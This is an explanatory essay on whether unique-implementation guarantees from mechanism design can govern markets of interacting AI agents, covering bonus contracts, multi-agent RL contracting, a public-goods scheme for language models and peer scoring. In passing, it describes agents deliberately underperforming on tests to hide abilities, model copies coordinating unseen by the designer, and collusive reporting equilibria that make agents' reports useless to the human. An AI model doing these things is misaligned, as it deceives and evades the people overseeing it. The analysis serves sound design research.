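# Whether unique-implementation guarantees can govern interacting AI agents

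## What unique implementation promises and what it assumes

Mechanism design, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how to write rules for parties who have their own goals and information. Standard examples are auctions, voting procedures and pay schemes. Unique implementation, also called full implementation, is a demanding standard that requires every equilibrium under the rules to give an acceptable result, so it does not matter which one the participants settle into. Economists developed the idea for people and firms, but it may also be useful in markets and protocols where AI agents (programs that buy, sell, bid or negotiate for an owner) deal mostly with one another.

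### The definitions

A mechanism is a set of rules for an interaction that specifies what each agent may do or report and what outcome and payments follow. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the notion in 1960, describing a system in which participants send messages and a rule, announced beforehand, assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the Nobel prize that Hurwicz shared with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, dates the field from that work.

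To predict what will happen under a set of rules, the designer also needs an assumption about how the agents play, which game theorists call a solution concept. Any guarantee holds only under the assumption used in its proof. The usual one is Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. If an agent has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best for it whatever the others do, the designer can make a much stronger prediction. Iterated dominance repeatedly deletes any strategy that does worse than some other one against everything the other agents might still play, and keeps what is left. In games with several stages, subgame perfection requires a Nash equilibrium from every point of the game onward, which excludes threats that nobody would carry out.

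A mechanism can meet the unique-implementation requirement under one solution concept and fail it under another. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. Suppose bidder A values the item at 10 and bidder B values it at 8. If both bid truthfully, A wins. But it is also a Nash equilibrium for B to bid 100 and A to bid 0. B then gets the item for nothing, and A could win it only by paying 100. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026), a survey of sixty years of the field, notes that a mechanism in which truth-telling is dominant may still have untruthful Nash equilibria with a different outcome.

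Partial implementation means that at least one equilibrium of the mechanism produces the desired outcome, though others may not. Full implementation means that every equilibrium produces a desired outcome. Strictly, unique implementation is full implementation in which only one desired outcome or action profile can occur in equilibrium, but the term is also used more generally for such guarantees.

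Much of mechanism design settles for partial implementation, largely because of the revelation principle, a result from the 1970s. The principle states that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a simpler mechanism with the same outcome, in which agents only report their private information and truthful reporting is an equilibrium. A designer can therefore search among these simple mechanisms and ignore the rest. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that the principle does not deal with the other equilibria. The participants may end up in a bad one.

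The Academy credits Maskin with the first general solution, in a 1977 paper published two decades later. Maskin (1999) says a mechanism implements a social choice rule if two conditions hold whatever the individuals' preferences: every outcome that is optimal under the rule can arise as a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium is optimal. The second condition matters more for governing agents, because the first adds something only when several outcomes are acceptable.

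Novikov expresses the difference between the standards in terms that apply to contracts. Let u be the rules the designer picks, P(u) the set of equilibria under those rules, and Φ(u, y) the designer's payoff when the agents play y. A designer who trusts the agents to choose the equilibrium she likes best will score the rules by the maximum of Φ over P(u), while one who doesn't will use the minimum. Contract theorists who require unique implementation judge a contract by its worst equilibrium, so they use the minimum.

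### A contract for two agents

A principal, the party who writes the contract, has a project and two agents. Each agent either works, at a cost of 1 to itself, or shirks at no cost. The project succeeds with probability 0.2 if neither works, 0.4 if one works and 0.9 if both do. The agents choose at the same time. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds, so all she can offer is a bonus on success, and she cannot charge anyone for failure. (If she could see effort, she could simply pay each agent slightly more than 1 for working.)

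If an agent expects its partner to work, working too raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.9, which is worth half its bonus. Effort costs 1, so a bonus of 2 is just enough to make working worthwhile. With a bonus of 2 for each agent, "both work" is an equilibrium, and the principal expects to pay 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

"Both shirk" is also an equilibrium. If an agent expects its partner to shirk, working raises the chance of success only from 0.2 to 0.4. With a bonus of 2, that increase is worth 0.4, less than the cost of 1. So if each agent expects the other to shirk, both do, and the project succeeds one time in five. Each agent then gets 0.4 instead of 0.8, but neither can do better by acting alone. Bengt Holmström's group penalty, a well-known remedy for free riding in teams, has the same flaw. Everyone receives the agreed payment if the joint result reaches a target, and nobody receives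 anything otherwise. Novikov points out that the efficient outcome is then only one Nash equilibrium among others, which may include one where nobody makes any effort.

Raising both bonuses slightly does not get rid of the problem. At 2.1 each, an agent that works gains 0.05 if its partner also works and loses 0.58 if its partner shirks, so working is worthwhile only if the agent thinks its partner is more than about 92 percent likely to work. If the two bonuses are equal, they must exceed 5 to rule out "both shirk", because only then does an agent gain by working alone (0.2 × 5 = 1). The expected total payment is then about 9.

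Treating the agents unequally costs the principal less. The principal offers agent 1 a bonus slightly above 5 and agent 2 a bonus slightly above 2. Agent 1 then prefers working to shirking, whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 can infer that agent 1 will work, and given that, a bonus slightly above 2 is enough to make agent 2 work too. The table shows each agent's expected bonus minus its cost of effort, using bonuses of 5.1 and 2.1.

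| What the agents do | Chance of success | Payoffs to agents 1 and 2, bonuses 2 and 2 | Payoffs to agents 1 and 2, bonuses 5.1 and 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.9 | 0.80 and 0.80 | 3.59 and 0.89 |
| Only agent 1 works | 0.4 | −0.20 and 0.80 | 1.04 and 0.84 |
| Only agent 2 works | 0.4 | 0.80 and −0.20 | 2.04 and −0.16 |
| Both shirk | 0.2 | 0.40 and 0.40 | 1.02 and 0.42 |

With the unequal bonuses, "both work" is the only equilibrium, and two rounds of iterated dominance are enough to reach it. The expected bill is about 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. At bonuses of exactly 5 and 2, the agents would be indifferent and "both shirk" would survive, so the principal must pay slightly more, though she can come as close to 6.3 as she likes. Uniqueness therefore costs her an extra 2.7, or 75 percent of the original bill of 3.6.

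Whether the guarantee is worth paying for depends on how much the principal values success. If success is worth 20 to her, the guaranteed contract leaves her 18 − 6.3 = 11.7 on average. The cheap contract leaves her 14.4 if both agents work and 3.2 if both shirk, so the guarantee is better if she thinks the chance that both shirk is above roughly 24 percent. If success is worth 100, that threshold falls to 4 percent. If success is worth less than 9, offering no bonuses is better than paying for the guarantee. The cheap contract would still be better than no bonuses at values between about 5.1 and 9, but only if she could count on the agents to coordinate on working.

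### Divide and conquer

In this way of contracting, which economists call "divide and conquer," the principal pays one agent enough to act alone, then pays the next just enough to follow. The idea goes back to Ilya Segal and Eyal Winter. Segal's *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (2003) studies a principal who contracts separately with many agents when her trade with each affects the others. It examines what changes when she cannot steer them to her preferred equilibrium. Winter's *Incentives and Discrimination* (2004) studies teams whose members' effort is hidden, and the two-agent contract is a case of his model.

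Halac (2024), in *Contracting for Coordination*, a lecture that brings these strands together, gives the general recipe. Line the agents up in some order. Offer each one the bonus that makes it indifferent between working and shirking, on the supposition that everyone before it in the line works and everyone after it shirks. With hidden effort, the bonus for the agent in place k is

b(k) = c(k) / [P(k) − P(k − 1)]

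where c(k) is that agent's cost of effort and P(k) is the chance of success when k agents work. In the example this gives 1/0.2 = 5 and 1/0.5 = 2. A sliver on top of each bonus makes "everyone works" the only equilibrium. Halac also states the converse, which is what makes the recipe more than a clever trick: whatever scheme secures uniqueness, some line-up of this kind secures it at no greater cost. So 6.3 really is the floor, at least for contracts that all the agents can see.

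So far, the agents' efforts have been complements, meaning that one agent's work makes another's more productive. When efforts are substitutes, the principal pays nothing extra for uniqueness. If the middle probability in the example is 0.7 instead of 0.4, an agent whose partner works adds only 0.2 to the chance of success, so the principal must pay each agent slightly more than 5 just to make "both work" an equilibrium. But an agent whose partner shirks adds 0.5, so a bonus of 5 is far more than it needs to work. The same bonus therefore rules out every equilibrium in which someone shirks. The risk of a bad equilibrium, and the cost of removing it, arise in settings where agents want to do what the others do. Halac's examples include bank runs, joint investment and goods that become more useful as more people buy them.

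Besides its expense, the approach has the drawback of paying agents unequally. The two agents are identical and do the same thing, yet one gets two and a half times the other's bonus. Winter also found that negligible differences between agents can produce large differences in reward. In the example, if agent 2's cost of effort is 1.01 instead of 1, putting agent 1 first costs 5 + 2.02 = 7.02 in bonuses, and putting agent 2 first costs 5.05 + 2 = 7.05. The cheapest contract therefore gives the large bonus to agent 1 because of a one percent difference in cost of effort.

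The same logic applies to markets. In one of Halac's examples, a firm raises 30 units of capital from two investors, one with 20 and one with 10, who could each earn 10 percent in a safe asset. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the capital invested divided by 30, and the firm pays returns only on success. If each investor were sure the other would invest, the firm could promise both 10 percent, at a cost of 3. To be certain that both invest, the firm promises the large investor 15 percent, which gives an expected return of 10 percent even if the small investor stays out. It can then promise the small investor 10 percent, for a total cost of 4. If the firm started with the small investor, it would have to promise that investor 30 percent, and the total cost would be 5. In this example, the cheaper order gives the larger investor the better terms.

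In some games, a principal who is merely cautious about which equilibrium agents will play would choose the same contract as one who expects the worst. Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* shows this for games in which a single function, the potential, tracks every agent's gains from changing its action, up to a weight for each agent. In these games, one ranked contract is optimal under every assumption about equilibrium selection that is more pessimistic than assuming that agents maximize the potential. This partly answers the objection that judging a contract by its worst equilibrium is too pessimistic.

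The price also falls if the principal can keep each agent's contract secret from the other, as Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020) showed in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*. Applied to the running example, their scheme has the principal draw one of three pairs of bonuses with equal probability: 5 and 2.86, 2.86 and 2.86, or 2.86 and 2 (with a tiny amount added to each bonus). She tells each agent only its own bonus.

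Agent 1 works if it is offered 5, whatever else it believes. If agent 2 is offered 2.86, it knows there is an even chance that agent 1 was offered 5 and will certainly work. On average, agent 2's own effort then adds at least 0.35 to the chance of success, and 0.35 × 2.86 is about 1, which is enough for it to work. Knowing this, agent 1 also works when offered 2.86, and knowing that, agent 2 works when offered 2. The principal's expected payment is about 5.5. Adding more steps like these brings it down towards 5.1, with both agents receiving about 2.86 and no discrimination between them. The saving depends on keeping each agent's contract secret from the other. Halac and colleagues showed that if the agents can verifiably disclose their contracts to each other, the principal must pay as much as under the public scheme.

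### What the guarantee takes for granted

The argument that both agents must work is short and valid, but it relies on five assumptions that the contract does nothing to secure.

1. The designer knows the possible objectives. Maskin's definition lets her be ignorant of which preferences the agents have, but she must know the range they come from. The two-agent contract needs more than that: she has to know that effort costs 1 and that the agents care about bonuses minus effort. If agent 1's true cost is 1.2, a bonus of 5.1 no longer makes it work alone, and "both shirk" is an equilibrium again. In an AI agent market, an owner's instructions or the training process may have given an agent a goal that the designer never considered.

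2. Everyone can compute the reasoning. Agent 1 has only to notice that working is better in every case. Agent 2 has to work out that agent 1 will notice this, and at a bonus of 2.1 it needs to be more than 92 percent sure. With ten agents in the line, the last one relies on nine others having reasoned correctly, and mechanisms that replace large bonuses with small fines can require many more steps. The designer has a computation of her own, since ten agents who affect one another in different ways can stand in 3,628,800 different orders. AI agents might stop partway along such a chain, or might choose by habits from training that do not follow it at all.

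3. The agents act separately. Nash equilibrium rules out gains from deviating alone and nothing else. A side contract is an enforceable agreement among agents, outside the mechanism, on how to play it and share the gains. The two-agent contract happens to withstand one, because the agents' combined payoff is 4.48 when both work and only 1.44 when both shirk. The second-price auction does not: bidder B can agree to bid 0, which lets bidder A win for nothing instead of paying 8, and the two can split the saving. AI agents that can exchange messages, or that run on copies of the same model, might coordinate in ways that the designer neither allowed for nor can see.

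4. The set of agents is fixed. As Novikov observes, mechanism design takes the participants as given and designs the rules around them. If agent 1 drops out of the contract, agent 2's bonus of 2.1 gives it no reason to work. If a single owner turns out to control both agents, total bonuses slightly above 2.86 would have been enough to make the owner run both at full effort, and the principal is paying 7. In an open market, anyone could add copies of an agent, withdraw it or replace it with a retrained version while the rules stay the same.

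5. The agents believe the promised payments and penalties, and whoever has to pay can afford them. The principal must have about 7 ready whenever the project succeeds, and she must be unable to back out. The size of agent 1's bonus is also peculiar: it covers the case where agent 1 works alone, which never happens if the contract does its job. Suppose agent 1 sees a one-in-twenty chance that the principal will not pay. The promise of 5.1 is then worth about 4.85 to it, less than the 5 it needs, and the bad equilibrium returns. Many other mechanisms rest on an off-path punishment, a penalty or payment promised for behaviour that does not occur if the mechanism works, and an AI agent with no assets and an easily discarded identity may have little to lose from a fine.

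## The case for building agent markets on such guarantees

Several of these assumptions seem unrealistic for people, who miscalculate and often cannot prove what they did. Supporters expect software agents to meet the assumptions better. In the 1990s they could only make forecasts, but researchers have since proved theorems about learning agents and run experiments with them.

### Forecasts about rational software

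The economist Hal Varian made the case early, in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents* (1995), a paper for a workshop on electronic commerce. He accepted the criticism that game theory takes a "hyper-rational" view of human behaviour, but suggested that this view might suit software agents, because they would presumably compute much better than people. He also suggested that mechanism design might find its most practical use with them. These were forecasts, and he gave no data to support them.

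Varian did give a set of rules for such agents, the generalized Vickrey auction. Each participant reports how much it values every possible allocation. The auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each participant for the loss its presence causes the others. Varian's example has three identical units and two buyers. Buyer 1 values a first, second and third unit at 10, 8 and 5, and buyer 2 values them at 9, 7 and 6. The total is highest, at 27, when buyer 1 gets two units and buyer 2 gets one. Without buyer 1, buyer 2 would have had all three units, worth 22 to it, instead of one worth 9, so buyer 1 pays 13. By the same calculation, buyer 2 pays 5. Truth-telling is a dominant strategy because, given a buyer's true report, the auctioneer already picks the allocation that leaves that buyer best off after payment.

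Varian thought that software agents particularly needed rules like these. A buying agent must be given the most its owner would pay, and a seller that discovers this figure can charge exactly that. A selling agent that accepts any offer above its secret minimum has a similar weakness, because a buyer can start at zero and raise the offer in small steps until the agent accepts. Varian argued that if truth-telling is a dominant strategy, the agent no longer needs to hide its limit. That is right as long as whoever runs the auction follows the rules after reading the bids.

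He also described an auction whose rules had a gap. In 1993 a company called Ucom won an Australian satellite-television licence with a bid of A$212 million, then defaulted. The next-highest bid was also Ucom's, and after several more defaults it got the licence for A$117 million. Software that computes well would presumably be good at finding such gaps.

Varian's auctions do not meet the standard of full implementation under Nash equilibrium, as the second-price auction between A and B showed. In that auction's bad equilibrium, B bids 100 for an item worth 8 to it. This bid is weakly dominated, since it never does better than a bid of 8 and does worse whenever A bids between 8 and 100. A rule that only makes truth-telling dominant therefore gets rid of the bad equilibrium if agents never play weakly dominated strategies, as Varian's forecast implies, but not if they sometimes do.

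Twenty years later, the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman turned the forecast into a research programme in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence* (2015). They described AI research as an attempt to build *machina economicus*, a synthetic version of the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks. They asked how to design the rules for an economy of AIs if researchers succeed, or come close enough for the description to be useful. They expected economists' theories of design to be more relevant to such agents than to people, and the rules to look quite different from those made for people. All of this depends on how rational the agents turn out to be. Researchers have begun to check this by testing language models on rules that make truth-telling the dominant strategy.

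### Contracts that the agents write themselves

The theorems concern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. When several such programs share an environment, each may learn to pursue its own reward at the expense of the group. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024), in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proved that binding contracts among the agents can remove this problem. Their article is the journal version of work that first appeared as *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022). They add a contracting stage to the game:

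1. One agent proposes a contract, which lists transfers of reward between agents and the conditions that trigger them.
2. The other agents accept or reject it.
3. If they all accept, they play the game and the transfers follow automatically. If any agent rejects, they play the original game with no transfers.

According to the theorem, if the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the enlarged game gives the agents the highest total reward they could achieve. This holds for all Markov games, in which the next state of the environment depends only on the current state and the agents' actions, provided the agents can fully observe the state. In the 2022 paper's example, a Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate, and a fine of 1.5 for defecting makes cooperation worthwhile.

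The two-agent contract from the previous section shows why the bad equilibria disappear. Suppose the principal offers the cheap bonuses of 2 and 2, so that each agent gets 0.8 if both work and 0.4 if both shirk. Now suppose the agents also sign a contract that makes anyone who shirks pay their partner 0.7. If the partner works, an agent gets 0.8 by working and 0.1 by shirking. If the partner shirks, an agent gets −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5 by working and 0.4 by shirking, because the two fines cancel out. Working is now a dominant strategy, and the principal still expects to pay only 3.6.

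The agents also have to want this contract. Suppose that without one they would both shirk, and that agent 1 makes the proposal. Agent 2 accepts anything that gives it more than 0.4. Subgame perfection rules out a threat to hold out for more, because agent 2 would only hurt itself by carrying it out. The two agents can earn at most 1.6 between them, and only if both work, so agent 1 can get at most 1.2. It can get as close to 1.2 as it likes by proposing the fine of 0.7 together with a flat payment from agent 2 of just under 0.4. Agent 1 would not propose a contract that led someone to shirk, because that would leave less to divide. If both agents would have worked without a contract, neither can use one to gain at the other's expense, and both still work.

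The general argument has the same form. Let W be the largest total reward the agents can reach, and let d(i) be what agent i would get without a contract. The proposer, agent 1, can get at most

W − [d(2) + d(3) + … + d(n)]

With a rich enough set of contracts, the proposer can get as close to this amount as it likes by fining every departure from the best joint plan and paying each of the other agents slightly more than d(i). An outcome with a total below W would leave the proposer short of this amount, so no such outcome can be an equilibrium. The proposer takes the whole gain, so this scheme is as unequal as divide and conquer.

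The proof depends on three details of the procedure. First, what the agents do after a rejection must not depend on which offer they rejected. Otherwise agent 2 could reject an unwelcome offer and switch to whichever equilibrium of the original game hurts the proposer most, and the proposer might prefer to offer nothing. This condition holds if the agents' behaviour depends only on the current state, as is usual in work on Markov games. Second, if several agents have to answer, they should answer one after another. If they answer simultaneously, two agents might both reject because neither would change the outcome by accepting alone. Third, there must be only one proposer, because the guarantee fails with two, according to the 2022 paper.

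The most demanding condition is that the contract must depend on the state and on every agent's actions, so someone has to observe both. If the principal in the two-agent example could see who worked, she could pay for effort directly, at a total cost of about 2, and would not need the agents' contract. The theorem therefore does not solve the problem of hidden effort. It is more useful when the agents' actions are visible but the designer does not know what the agents want. She then only has to provide a language for contracts and a way to enforce them, and the agents can write the terms, though the proposer still has to know what the others would accept.

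"Best for the group" means best for the agents who sign the contract. Bidders in a second-price auction, for example, could use the same procedure to enforce a side contract at the seller's expense. A market that offers agents binding contracts therefore has to decide who may sign them and what they may cover.

Haupt and colleagues also have a weaker result for cases where agents see only part of what is happening. Richer sets of contracts still lead to higher total reward, but the guarantee of a full optimum no longer applies.

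The experiments in the 2022 paper used groups of two, four and eight agents across five games, which ranged from one-move dilemmas to simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. Agents that could sign contracts collected more total reward than agents that learned separately without them. But at the start of training, an agent has never acted under a contract, so it cannot tell a good one from a bad one and may learn to reject them all. Haupt and colleagues therefore trained the agents first to act under many different contracts and only then to propose and accept them. This extra training was necessary because the theorem shows where such agents can settle but does not guarantee that they will learn to get there. Eight agents is also a small group compared with most markets.

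### A public-goods game for language models

Large language models are closer to the agents that people now use. In *Everyone Contributes!*, a paper at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) designed a scheme that gives groups of these models a unique equilibrium, called MAC-SPGG (Multi-Agent Cooperation Sequential Public Goods Game). In a public-goods game, each member of a group gives something up to contribute while everyone shares the benefit, so each has an incentive to leave the work to the others.

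The models in MAC-SPGG work on a task in turn. Each sees either the previous model's output or all the outputs so far, and the last model's output is the group's answer. Let c(i) be the quality score of model i's own output, C the score of the group's answer, B the score needed for success and n the number of models. Model i's reward is

R(i) = −cost(i) + (ρ/n) × C − P × [1 if C < B, otherwise 0] + γ × (c(i)/B) × C

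The designer chooses ρ, which sets the size of the shared reward; P, a penalty on everyone if the group fails; and γ, a bonus that rises with both the model's own score and the group's.

Liang and colleagues assume that every output has a minimum positive quality and that each additional unit of quality costs more to produce than the last. They require ρ/n to exceed every model's cost of producing one more unit, even at the highest quality. P must exceed anything a model could gain by letting the group fail, and γ must exceed a bound that falls as ρ rises. Under these conditions, they prove that there is exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every model contributes and the group succeeds.

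The proof for *Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2025), set out in the appendix to an earlier preprint, works backwards from the last model. Whatever the others have done, that model's reward keeps rising with its own quality, so it contributes the maximum. The model before it can predict this, and the same reasoning applies to it and to each earlier model, back to the first.

The guarantee depends mostly on the requirement on ρ. A public-goods game is a dilemma because a contributor bears the whole cost and gets back only a fraction of the benefit. Here the designer makes the shared reward so large that the fraction alone covers the cost. This is equivalent to paying both agents more than 5 in the two-agent contract, the expensive way to rule out "both shirk". With ten models, ρ would have to be more than ten times the highest marginal cost.

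The preprint's proof also differs from its system. The proof treats the group's score as the sum of the contributions, while the system uses only the last model's score. If the last model ignores what an earlier one wrote, the earlier model's effort doesn't change its share of the group reward, and only the γ bonus encourages that effort. In the preprint's worked example with three agents, ρ = 1.8 and γ = 1.5, the contributions are 0.267, 1 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The group succeeds, but the first agent does about a quarter of what it could. The example does not satisfy the theorem's conditions, because it allows contributions of zero, and for an agent to stop at 0.267, the burden of further effort must outweigh its 0.6 share of the reward. The preprint acknowledges that the result rests partly on language models being unable to contribute nothing, whereas a rational person might well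 do so.

Liang and colleagues tested a combination of three small open models, SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen3 (8 billion). Each model had its own controller, which learned from the rewards how to set the model up for its turn. The table compares the results with the best of the three models working alone and with the best of the other group methods they tried, such as majority voting and debate.

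| Test | Best single model | Best other group method | MAC-SPGG, each sees the previous output | MAC-SPGG, each sees all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing code, % passed) | 72.6 | 70.7 | 67.1 | 73.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, % correct) | 70 | 71 | 75 | 69 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics, % correct) | 92 | 89 | 95 | 93 |
| SummEval (summaries, score out of 5) | 4.68 | 4.59 | 4.45 | 4.73 |

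One of the two versions of MAC-SPGG comes first on every test, though not always the same one, and the margins are small. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the better version leads the best single model by two problems. The summary scores come from an evaluator that the authors trained themselves. MAC-SPGG also used fewer tokens (the units of text that models read and write) than the other group methods.

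Comparing results with and without the mechanism gives stronger support. Adding it raised accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points on GSM8K and by 1 to 12 points on MMLU, depending on the models and what they could see. But the comparison does not show that the unique equilibrium caused the improvement. To test that, the researchers would have had to keep the training and reduce the rewards until free riding became an equilibrium again. They would also have had to check whether any model could gain by contributing less, which accuracy scores do not measure.

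The order of the models mattered at least as much as the incentives. When SmolLM2, the smallest model, went last, accuracy was between 44 and 56 percent on MMLU and between 61 and 72 percent on GSM8K. When either of the larger models went last, accuracy was between 69 and 78 percent on MMLU and between 90 and 96 percent on GSM8K. A guarantee that every agent tries its hardest is therefore of little use if the weakest one goes last.

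### What software makes easier

Supporters can also argue that having a program carry out the rules can remove the doubts about payment that would bring "both shirk" back. If the principal deposits the bonuses in advance with a program that releases them on success, whether on a market operator's server or on a blockchain, she can no longer change her mind. The program still needs a reliable report of whether the project succeeded.

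Records matter even more, because hidden effort makes the guarantee expensive. An operator can log every message an agent sends and every tool it uses. If the log shows who worked, the cost of making "both work" the only equilibrium falls from 6.3 to about 2. But an agent can send many messages without doing anything useful, so logs help most when the task leaves evidence that someone can check, such as code that passes its tests or a delivery that arrives.

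Training rewards also need not cost money. They are just numbers, so a developer can set the bonuses at 5.1 and 2.1, or at 50 each, and pay nothing extra. MAC-SPGG relies on this when it makes the shared reward larger than any individual cost. This is an advantage when one owner runs all the agents. In a market where agents belong to different owners, no single designer controls their training, so the bonuses have to be real payments.

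Even a small risk that both agents in a pair will shirk can justify a unique-implementation guarantee when success is valuable enough. When one process depends on many pairs, the risk that at least one fails is larger. If each of ten pairs coordinates 96 percent of the time, independently of the rest, all ten do so only about two times in three. People stuck in a bad equilibrium may have time to notice and talk their way out of it, but fast agents could complete thousands of transactions before anyone looks. Copies of a single model would probably not fail independently. They might coordinate more reliably than strangers do, but if they did settle on the bad equilibrium, they could do so in every pair at once.

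## The rival views: one good equilibrium is enough, or equilibrium is the wrong basis

Much of the recent work on governing AI agents does not aim for unique implementation. Some researchers accept a mechanism with one good equilibrium, because a designer may be able to get the agents to play it without paying to remove the other equilibria. Other researchers doubt that AI agents will play any equilibrium a designer can predict, and would rely more on checking who takes part, watching what the agents do and limiting the harm they can cause.

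### Settling for one good equilibrium

In the two-agent contract, uniqueness cost the principal an extra 2.7. If she can tell both agents to work, and each expects the other to comply, she can offer the smaller bonuses and save that amount.

Theorists often start from partial implementation, which requires only that one equilibrium be good. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, adopts it explicitly in a general framework for AI agents whose abilities, information and aims may change over time. This lets him extend the revelation principle to agents that report, learn more and then choose an action that may be hidden from others. An agent in his model can hide an ability, for instance by deliberately doing badly in a test, but cannot fake one it lacks. The designer still need only consider mechanisms in which agents report honestly and then follow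 the recommended actions. This makes a very large problem manageable but, like the original principle, does not rule out other equilibria.

### Peer scoring

Peer scoring is a good test of this approach because its potential benefits are large and its other equilibria are easy to find. A designer who cannot check an agent's report asks a second agent and rewards each according to how well its report predicts the other's. This can work when agents with different information expect different reports from each other. To score a report, the designer works out what an honest agent making it would expect the other to report, then compares that with the other's actual report.

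Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, use peer scoring to steer AI agents whose preferences and abilities the designer does not know. They call an agent's preferences, abilities and beliefs its type. If an agent reports type r and the other reports s, its score is

q(r, s) = 2 × p(s | r) − [sum of p(s′ | r)² over every possible report s′]

where p(s | r) is the probability that an honest agent of type r gives to the other reporting s. Under this rule, an agent expects the highest score when it reports its true type, as long as the other agent is honest. A lie costs it the squared distance between the true forecast and the false one.

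The full reward multiplies this score by a constant Λ. It also subtracts whatever an agent of the reported type would privately gain from the actions the designer wants, so an honest agent's total payoff depends only on the score. An agent that takes any other action receives an infinite penalty. Let M be the most that an agent could gain by lying about its preferences, and δ the smallest squared distance between two types' forecasts. Honesty is then an equilibrium if Λ is at least M/δ. Rewards this large are feasible only in training. Bergemann and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many types, and no two hold the same beliefs about the other agents, a designer can set rewards that make any plan the agents are able to follow an equilibrium.

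They illustrate the result with two agents and a state of the world that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In state 1, both agents are of type H. In state 0, one is H and the other is L, and each is equally likely to be the L. The human gets 1 if both agents choose the action that matches the state and 0 otherwise, while each agent would rather choose 1 in either state. She therefore wants both to choose 1 only when both are H. An L agent knows that the other is H, and an H agent thinks so with probability 2/3. The formula gives these scores, before multiplying by Λ:

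| | Other agent reports H | Other agent reports L |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an H agent expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from reporting H and 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3 from reporting L. An L agent gets 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. Either type loses 2/9 by lying, so truth-telling is an equilibrium, in which the human learns the state and gets 1.

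The following calculation uses only the scores from Bergemann and colleagues' example, but does not appear in it. Suppose agent 1 always reports L and agent 2 always reports H, whatever their types, and both follow the recommended actions. Because agent 2 reports H, agent 1 gets 1 by reporting L and would get 7/9 by reporting H. Because agent 1 reports L, agent 2 gets 1/9 by reporting H and would get −1 by reporting L. Neither gains by deviating alone, so this too is an equilibrium. Since one report is always L, the recommended action is always 0, which matches the state half the time. The equilibrium is therefore worth 1/2 to the human, the same as she would get by ignoring both agents and ordering action 0 every time.

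Raising Λ does not help, because it multiplies every score. An agent with an honest partner then loses more by lying, but an agent with a dishonest partner also loses more by being honest.

The agents' interests do not clearly favour the truth either. An honest agent averages 3/4 × 5/9 + 1/4 × 1 = 2/3. Agent 1 would therefore prefer the bad equilibrium, which gives it 1, while agent 2 would prefer the truthful one. In a third equilibrium, each agent ignores its type and reports H with probability 5/6. Against a partner who does this, either report scores 2/3 on average, the same as telling the truth in the truthful equilibrium, and the human again gets 1/2.

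Bergemann and colleagues describe robust full implementation as important but leave it to future work. Another of their designs, for agents whose biases are linked in a known way, does have a unique equilibrium.

Tian extends peer scoring to agents that report repeatedly. For each possible lie, he divides what the agent would gain from it by what it would lose in score. The designer needs to scale the scores by the largest of these ratios. He assumes that the other agents are honest, so his result does not cover equilibria in which no agent is honest.

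He also finds that, even when the others are honest, a score of any finite scale can fail to deter small lies if types vary continuously, because a small lie hardly changes the forecast. Suppose an agent that understates its type by h gains 0.1 × h, while a score of scale w lowers its payoff by w × h². Deterring an understatement of 0.01 requires w to be at least 10. For an understatement of 0.001, w must be at least 100, and no finite w deters every understatement.

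### How bad the worst equilibrium can be

Other ways of eliciting information, like peer scoring, can have an equilibrium that makes the reports worthless. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) studies a decision-maker who relies on one informed agent. The agent cares only which decision is made, not whether it is right, and its choice of message doesn't directly affect its payoff.

In one of his examples, an auditor gives a bank a score from 0 to 1. Her payoff is the score if the bank has high standards and 1 minus the score if it does not. The bank always wants a high score but dislikes risk, so its utility is the square root of the score. If 40 percent of banks have high standards and the auditor receives no report, she does best to score every bank 0, which gives her an expected payoff of 0.6.

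If the auditor can commit to a rule, the best one gives a bank that reports high standards a score of 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise. A bank that reports low standards gets 1/9 for certain. Either report is worth 1/3 to the bank, so honesty is an equilibrium, and the auditor gets 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 8/9, or about 0.67. But because the bank is indifferent between the two reports, it could just as well choose one by tossing a coin. The auditor, still bound by her rule, would then get about 0.56, which is less than she would get without asking for a report.

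Iakovlev proves that this weakness is general in his model. The worst equilibrium leaves the decision-maker no better off than no communication would, whatever rule she fully commits to. The same is true if she makes no commitment.

A partial commitment can do better. Suppose the state is low or high, the decision is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent wants it to be as large as possible. Half the time, a fixed rule chooses 0 after the message "low" and 1 after "high". The rest of the time, a human decides after drawing her own conclusions from the message. The agent will use both messages only if they serve it equally well:

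½ × 0 + ½ × (human's choice after "low") = ½ × 1 + ½ × (human's choice after "high")

The human's choice after "low" must therefore be 1 higher than her choice after "high". That can only happen if "low" convinces her that the state is high and "high" convinces her that it is low. So the agent fully reveals the state, with the words reversed. But the fixed rule now gets every case wrong. Iakovlev's best mechanisms reduce this loss by using the human rarely and the rule otherwise. They need only a yes-or-no question, however much the agent knows.

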